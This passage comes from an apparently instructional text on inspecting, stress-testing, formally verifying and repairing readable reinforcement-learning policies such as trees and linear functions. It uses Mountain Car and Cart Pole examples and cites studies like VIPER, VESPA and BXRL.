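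One study compared people who used this procedure with people who didn't, in a strategy game played by a reinforcement-learning agent. Both groups could watch the game and see a full explanation of the agent's reasoning. On average, people who used the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, and they located faults more precisely. In earlier work by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues on the same procedure, participants said it helped them think logically about the agent, and some proved the agent's predictions wrong.

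The comparison tested the whole procedure, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from stating expectations first. The agent also planned ahead with a search tree and wasn't a readable function. The apartment experiments suggest that stating expectations first may help, since seeing the coefficients did no harm when people had already made their own estimates. But that evidence comes from comparing separate experiments, which differed in other ways too.

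For a small control task, the list of expectations can be short. It should include the expected action in several states, a reason for each, and the features that ought to matter. Kohler and colleagues print a linear policy for Mountain Car that is suitable for practice. It gives each action a score (not a predicted return) and takes the action with the highest one:

accelerate left: 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575

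do nothing: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630

accelerate right: −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054

Here are four expectations based on the physics of the task, followed by what the policy does:

| State | Expected action | Reason | Policy's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position -0.5, moving left at 0.02 | Left | Adds speed for the climb | Left |
| Position -0.5, moving right at 0.02 | Right | Adds speed for the climb | Right |
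| Position 0.3, moving right at 0.04 | Right | The flag is close | Do nothing |
| Position 0.45, at rest | Right | The engine is stronger than the slope here | Left |

A reader without a written expectation might wrongly explain the third row by deciding that the agent is saving fuel. In this version of Mountain Car, every step gives a reward of −1 whatever the car does, so saving fuel gains nothing. The explanation does work in the continuous version, where accelerating is penalized, and Marton and colleagues use it to explain why their tree for that version varies its acceleration with position. By Gymnasium's equations, the car in the third row reaches the flag in six steps whether it coasts or accelerates, so the odd choice is harmless there.

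The fourth row shows a real fault, similar to the rule-based agent's in the section on trees. The car drives back down into the valley instead of going straight to the flag. When the car is at rest, this policy accelerates right at positions below about -0.30 and left at positions above that. Accelerating left makes sense on the steep part of the hill but not near the top. More training wouldn't help, because a linear policy that accelerates right from rest at both -0.5 and 0.45 must also do so everywhere in between, including on the steep part.

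A mismatch doesn't prove that the agent is wrong, because the expectation may be mistaken. An expectation can also hide a fault if its writer doesn't know the task well enough. Someone who didn't know that the hill flattens out near the flag might have written "left" in the fourth row, thinking that a stationary car always needs a run-up, and the policy would have passed.

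## Turning a finding into a test before deployment

A reviewer who finds something odd in an action-value function still has to test whether it makes the agent fail, and how often. The linear policy for Mountain Car, for example, accelerates away from the flag when the car is at rest just below it. Ordinary test episodes may never put the car in that state, so a good average return doesn't rule out failure from there.

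### How many random episodes it takes

Suppose an agent enters a faulty region in 1% of episodes and fails every time it does. The probability that 100 random episodes all miss the region is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366, and for 300 episodes it is 0.049. Even if a test includes a failure, the average score may hardly change. A Cart Pole agent that scores 500 in 99 episodes and drops the pole at step 100 in one has an average of 496, above Gymnasium's threshold of 475.

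The same calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test without failures. If the true rate is p, n episodes all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 100 episodes without a failure, the rate could still be 3%. The limit applies only to the situations that the test draws from. If every episode starts with the cart near the middle of the track, 3,000 successes give little evidence about starts near the end.

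Some failures are too rare to find easily by random testing. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. The typical agent fell about once in 110,000 random episodes, so testers would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the 300,000 used to train it. The researchers then trained a network to predict falls from the starting pose, using records from earlier versions of the agent that fell more often. When they tested the final agent from the poses with the highest predicted risk, they found a fall after a median of 33 episodes. This works if the final agent fails in situations similar to those in which its earlier versions failed.

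Readable agents can have equally rare faults. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined six tree policies for Cart Pole with nearly perfect average scores. For one of them, 12 of 100 million random starts led to a failure within 200 steps. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start.

### Starting episodes inside the region

Reading the function shows which states to test. A path in a tree defines a box of states, and comparing two actions in a linear function defines a half-space, which is all the states on one side of the boundary between the two actions.

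For the linear Mountain Car policy, subtracting the scores shows that the car accelerates left wherever both of these hold:

1.732 × position − 39.067 × velocity + 0.521 > 0

1.174 × position − 53.422 × velocity + 1.205 > 0

At position 0.45, both conditions hold for any velocity below about 0.032, so the fault isn't limited to a car at rest. By Gymnasium's equations, a car at 0.45 moving right at 0.01 brakes, stops at about 0.479 and rolls back. It would have reached the flag in five steps at full throttle, or in six by coasting.

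The developer can now start episodes throughout this region and count the failures. No agent could avoid failure from some states, such as those where the pole is certain to pass 12 degrees, so it helps to run a better agent from the same starts. Only the failures that the better agent avoids count against the policy.

The developer also has to check that the states can occur in use. A box may contain combinations of features that the physics never produces, and a car may never arrive just below the flag so slowly. The developer can use logs of ordinary episodes to check whether the agent enters the region by itself, but these logs don't cover outside causes, such as a person stopping the car.

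Suppose the agent enters the region in 1% of ordinary episodes and fails in 60 of 200 test runs that start there. The region then causes a failure in about 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3% of episodes, or about three a day at 1,000 episodes a day. This estimate is reliable only if the test starts resemble the states in which the agent enters the region, and those states may all lie along one edge of the box.

Importance sampling generalizes this weighting. It weights each test episode by the ordinary probability of its starting state divided by that state's probability in the test. If half the test episodes start in a region that contains 1% of ordinary starts, each failure there counts as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. In a test of 1,000 episodes, 150 failures in the region contribute 150 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, to the estimated failure rate.

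As Uesato and colleagues explain, this estimate is correct on average as long as the test can start anywhere a failure is possible. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) therefore gives every starting state some chance of being selected. The method matters most for physical robots. At the failure rate in that paper, about 3.6 in 10,000, it takes roughly 2,800 ordinary runs to see one failure.

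Testing one region also doesn't show that the others are safe. Even if all 500 episodes outside the region succeed, the failure rate there could still be 0.6%, twice the estimated rate from the known fault.

If nobody has a hypothesis yet about what makes the system fail, a program can search for one that people can read. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) evolved short logical statements about how other road users behave over time, favouring statements that led to the most probable crashes. For a left turn at a junction, simulating traffic that fitted the best statements produced at least ten times as many failures as importance sampling.

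### Measuring a behaviour

A suspicion such as "brakes too late" is hard to compare between agents until someone turns it into a number. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, define a behaviour measure as any function that takes a policy and returns one number, with a higher number for a stronger behaviour. (The name stands for behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning.) Their measure of tailgating is

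average of (1 − probability of slowing down)

over a fixed set of observations in which the car is close behind another. A greedy policy either slows down or doesn't, so for such a policy the measure is just the share of these observations in which it fails to slow down. If it slows down in 150 of 200, the measure is 0.25.

The calculation needs no simulation, so a developer can quickly repeat it for ten training runs, or before and after a repair. For Mountain Car, a useful measure would be the share of states with positions between 0.4 and 0.5 and velocities from 0 to 0.01 in which the agent doesn't accelerate right. That share is 1 for the linear policy.

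Rachum and colleagues also built a collision measure for a simulated motorway. They picked six observations, two each for steering left, steering right and speeding up, in which the action had led to a crash two steps later. The measure is the average probability that a policy repeats those actions in the same observations. They tracked the measure through a training run in which the agent learned to drive faster, even though this led to more crashes.

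The result depends heavily on the choice of observations. One policy may start to overtake 20 metres behind another car and a second policy at 10 metres, so a developer who measures only the 20-metre case would wrongly conclude that the second policy doesn't overtake. A policy may also act arbitrarily in situations it never meets, which would distort the measure without affecting how the policy behaves in use. Finally, the measure counts actions and not their consequences, so a developer still needs test episodes to find out whether a car that brakes late crashes.

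### Proving that a tree is safe

Tests can reveal failures, but formal verification is used to try to prove that there are none. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), a verification program takes a trained policy and a safety property, and returns a counterexample, a guarantee or a list of unsafe regions. Trees suit this approach because each leaf assigns a single action or a simple formula to a box of states.

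VIPER, which imitates a neural network with a tree, is an early example. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed it to produce trees small enough to verify. The current tree plays the task, the network labels each state with the action it would have taken, and the program fits a new tree to all the labels so far. States where a wrong action would cost a lot of return get more weight. The researchers proved four kinds of property:

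| Task | What they proved | Model of the environment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | The agent never misses the ball | Exact equations | Under 5 seconds |
| Cart Pole, driving to the right | The pole stays up for the first 10 steps | Linear approximation | 1.5 seconds |
| Cart Pole, balancing | The system settles at zero if every feature starts within 0.03 of zero | Fifth-degree approximation | 3.9 seconds |
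| Atari Pong | In five states, small changes to the features don't change the action | None | Under 3 seconds per state |

In toy Pong, a wall replaces the opponent. The proof shows that a ball that starts in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies after each return, so the agent never loses. Z3, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a list of conditions, searched for a starting state from which the ball would not return in time.

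Verification found a counterexample for the tree, which had played perfectly in 50 test games. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers used the counterexample to find a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, then added a split at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there. Separately, they tried a slightly longer paddle. Both versions passed when they ran the verification again.

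For the balancing proof, the researchers also had to replace the original tree with one that imitates a classical controller. The original scored a perfect 200 but wasn't stable. An agent can get that score by keeping the pole up, without ever bringing the cart to rest.

Ten steps of Cart Pole last a fifth of a second. König and colleagues looked much further ahead with reachability analysis, which follows all the starting states at once:

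1. Put all the starting states in one box. In Cart Pole, every feature lies between -0.05 and 0.05.
2. Cut the box along the tree's splits, so that the agent takes the same action everywhere in each piece.
3. For each piece, calculate a box that contains every state the agent could reach in one step.
4. Stop if any of the new boxes extends beyond the safe limits. Otherwise, repeat from step 2.

The new boxes are slightly too large, so the method can prove that a region is safe but may also raise a false alarm about a safe one. False alarms were rare in a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions. Of the starting regions not proved safe, 98.6% contained a real episode in which the car missed the flag.

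All six Cart Pole policies passed for 10 steps, which agrees with the older result. None passed for 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. The researchers also made 21 trees with VIPER and found real failures before step 200 in 20 of them.

These proofs apply to one tree, one set of equations and a limited number of steps. If the real cart has friction, or its motor is weaker than in the equations, the proof no longer covers it. A proof about a surrogate model also doesn't carry over to the network it imitates. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) verified trees that imitated networks, then simulated the networks. The two sets of safety results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is encouraging, but the simulations used random episodes, which can miss rare failures.

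### Explaining which actions are safe

A shield is a program that runs alongside an agent and blocks unsafe actions. It is usually a huge table that nobody can read. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with small decision trees. Their method needs a finite list of states, the probability of every transition and a definition of what is unsafe. For each action in each state, it calculates the probability of something unsafe happening if the agent takes that action and then always takes the safest one available. The developer sets the highest acceptable risk, which divides the states into four categories:

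- **Safe:** every action is within the limit.
- **Critical:** some actions are within the limit and others are not.
- **Dangerous:** every action exceeds the limit, but nothing unsafe has happened yet.
- **Unsafe:** the agent has already broken the safety rule.

One tree sorts states into these categories, and other trees explain which actions the shield allows in critical and dangerous states. In the paper's example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. Because the distance is also less than 5 metres, the shield only allows the car to brake. If the user asks why the car can't keep its speed, a diagram shows it moving to position 5, where even braking can't prevent a collision.

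In the largest motorway task, the shield had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, while the tree of categories had 57 and the trees for actions averaged about 45. Rieder and colleagues measured only size and have not yet tested whether people understand the explanations.

The trees describe the task's dangers rather than the agent's behavior, so they are a useful reference for inspecting an agent. A developer can compare the agent's action in each critical region with the allowed actions, and start test episodes in the regions where the agent's action isn't allowed.

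### Repairing the agent

Adding a split by hand, as in toy Pong, works for a small tree with a well-understood fault. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, changed the training instead. They labelled state-action pairs recorded from neural-network agents as desirable or undesirable, then fitted a decision tree to the labels. An engineer can read and correct this tree. During retraining, the program reduces the reward whenever the tree classifies the agent's action as undesirable. With a setting of 0.1, a reward of 10 becomes 1 and a reward of -1 becomes -10. A reward of 0 stays the same, so the method needs changes for tasks that give a reward only at the end.

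| Task | Undesirable behaviour | Reduction | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, which controls internet traffic | Sending data more slowly when the network is almost perfect | About 60% | No loss, sometimes a gain |
| Traffic lights | Giving empty lanes a green light while others are jammed | 89.4% | Gain |
| Snake, a video game | Turning away from an apple with no obstacle nearby | About 93% | Loss of about 1.5% |

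The behaviour became much rarer but didn't disappear, so this method suits faults that are acceptable occasionally.

The paper also presents the trees as a way to discover what is wrong, but the evidence for that is weaker. For Aurora, the researchers labelled the data with a rule that required the ratio of sent to received packets to be below 1.2 at each of the last ten steps. The main path in the resulting tree had thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2. The tree had mostly recovered the rule behind its labels, so the engineers learned little new from it. The choice of features also mattered, because when the researchers used the features designed for Snake to describe the traffic lights, the tree's depth went from 10 to 20 and it became harder to read.

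König and colleagues changed where training episodes start and left the reward mostly unchanged. Their program traces each failing box back through the agent's earlier actions (ten steps in Cart Pole), because the agent has nothing left to learn once the pole has passed the limit. Half of the new training episodes start in those earlier regions. For comparison, they also ran the procedure with only ordinary starts.

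| Task and measure | Before repair | Starts in failing regions | Ordinary starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, runs with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Cart Pole, average number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | At least 92.7 | At least 85.2 |
| Cart Pole, average score out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |

The targeted starts helped, but much of the improvement came from extra training combined with repeated verification. Verification did not produce a proof covering all 200 steps for any Cart Pole policy, mostly because it ran out of memory.

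### Inspecting the repaired agent

The last row of the table shows why a repaired agent needs a new inspection. The Cart Pole policies became provably safe for longer at the start of an episode, but their average score fell by 73 points, a drop that a developer who repeated only the verification would have missed. König and colleagues suggest that the score fell because the repair episodes ended at step 200 while the score counts 500 steps.

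Correcting a linear function's predictions near the flag also changes its predictions on the opposite hill. A new split in a tree changes the action only in its own region, but the agent then reaches different states, including some it rarely visited before. If the developer repaired a network, any existing surrogate tree still describes the old version.

A repair that changes the reward also changes the meaning of the action values. If some steps in Mountain Car give a reward of -10 instead of -1, the lowest possible return with a discount factor of 0.99 becomes -1,000 instead of -100, so the old check on the bounds no longer applies.

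After retraining, the developer should read the whole new function and repeat the ordinary tests and the tests for the original fault. If the starting states from the fault tests were used in retraining, those tests need new ones, because the agent may have learned to handle the old states but still fail in others nearby.
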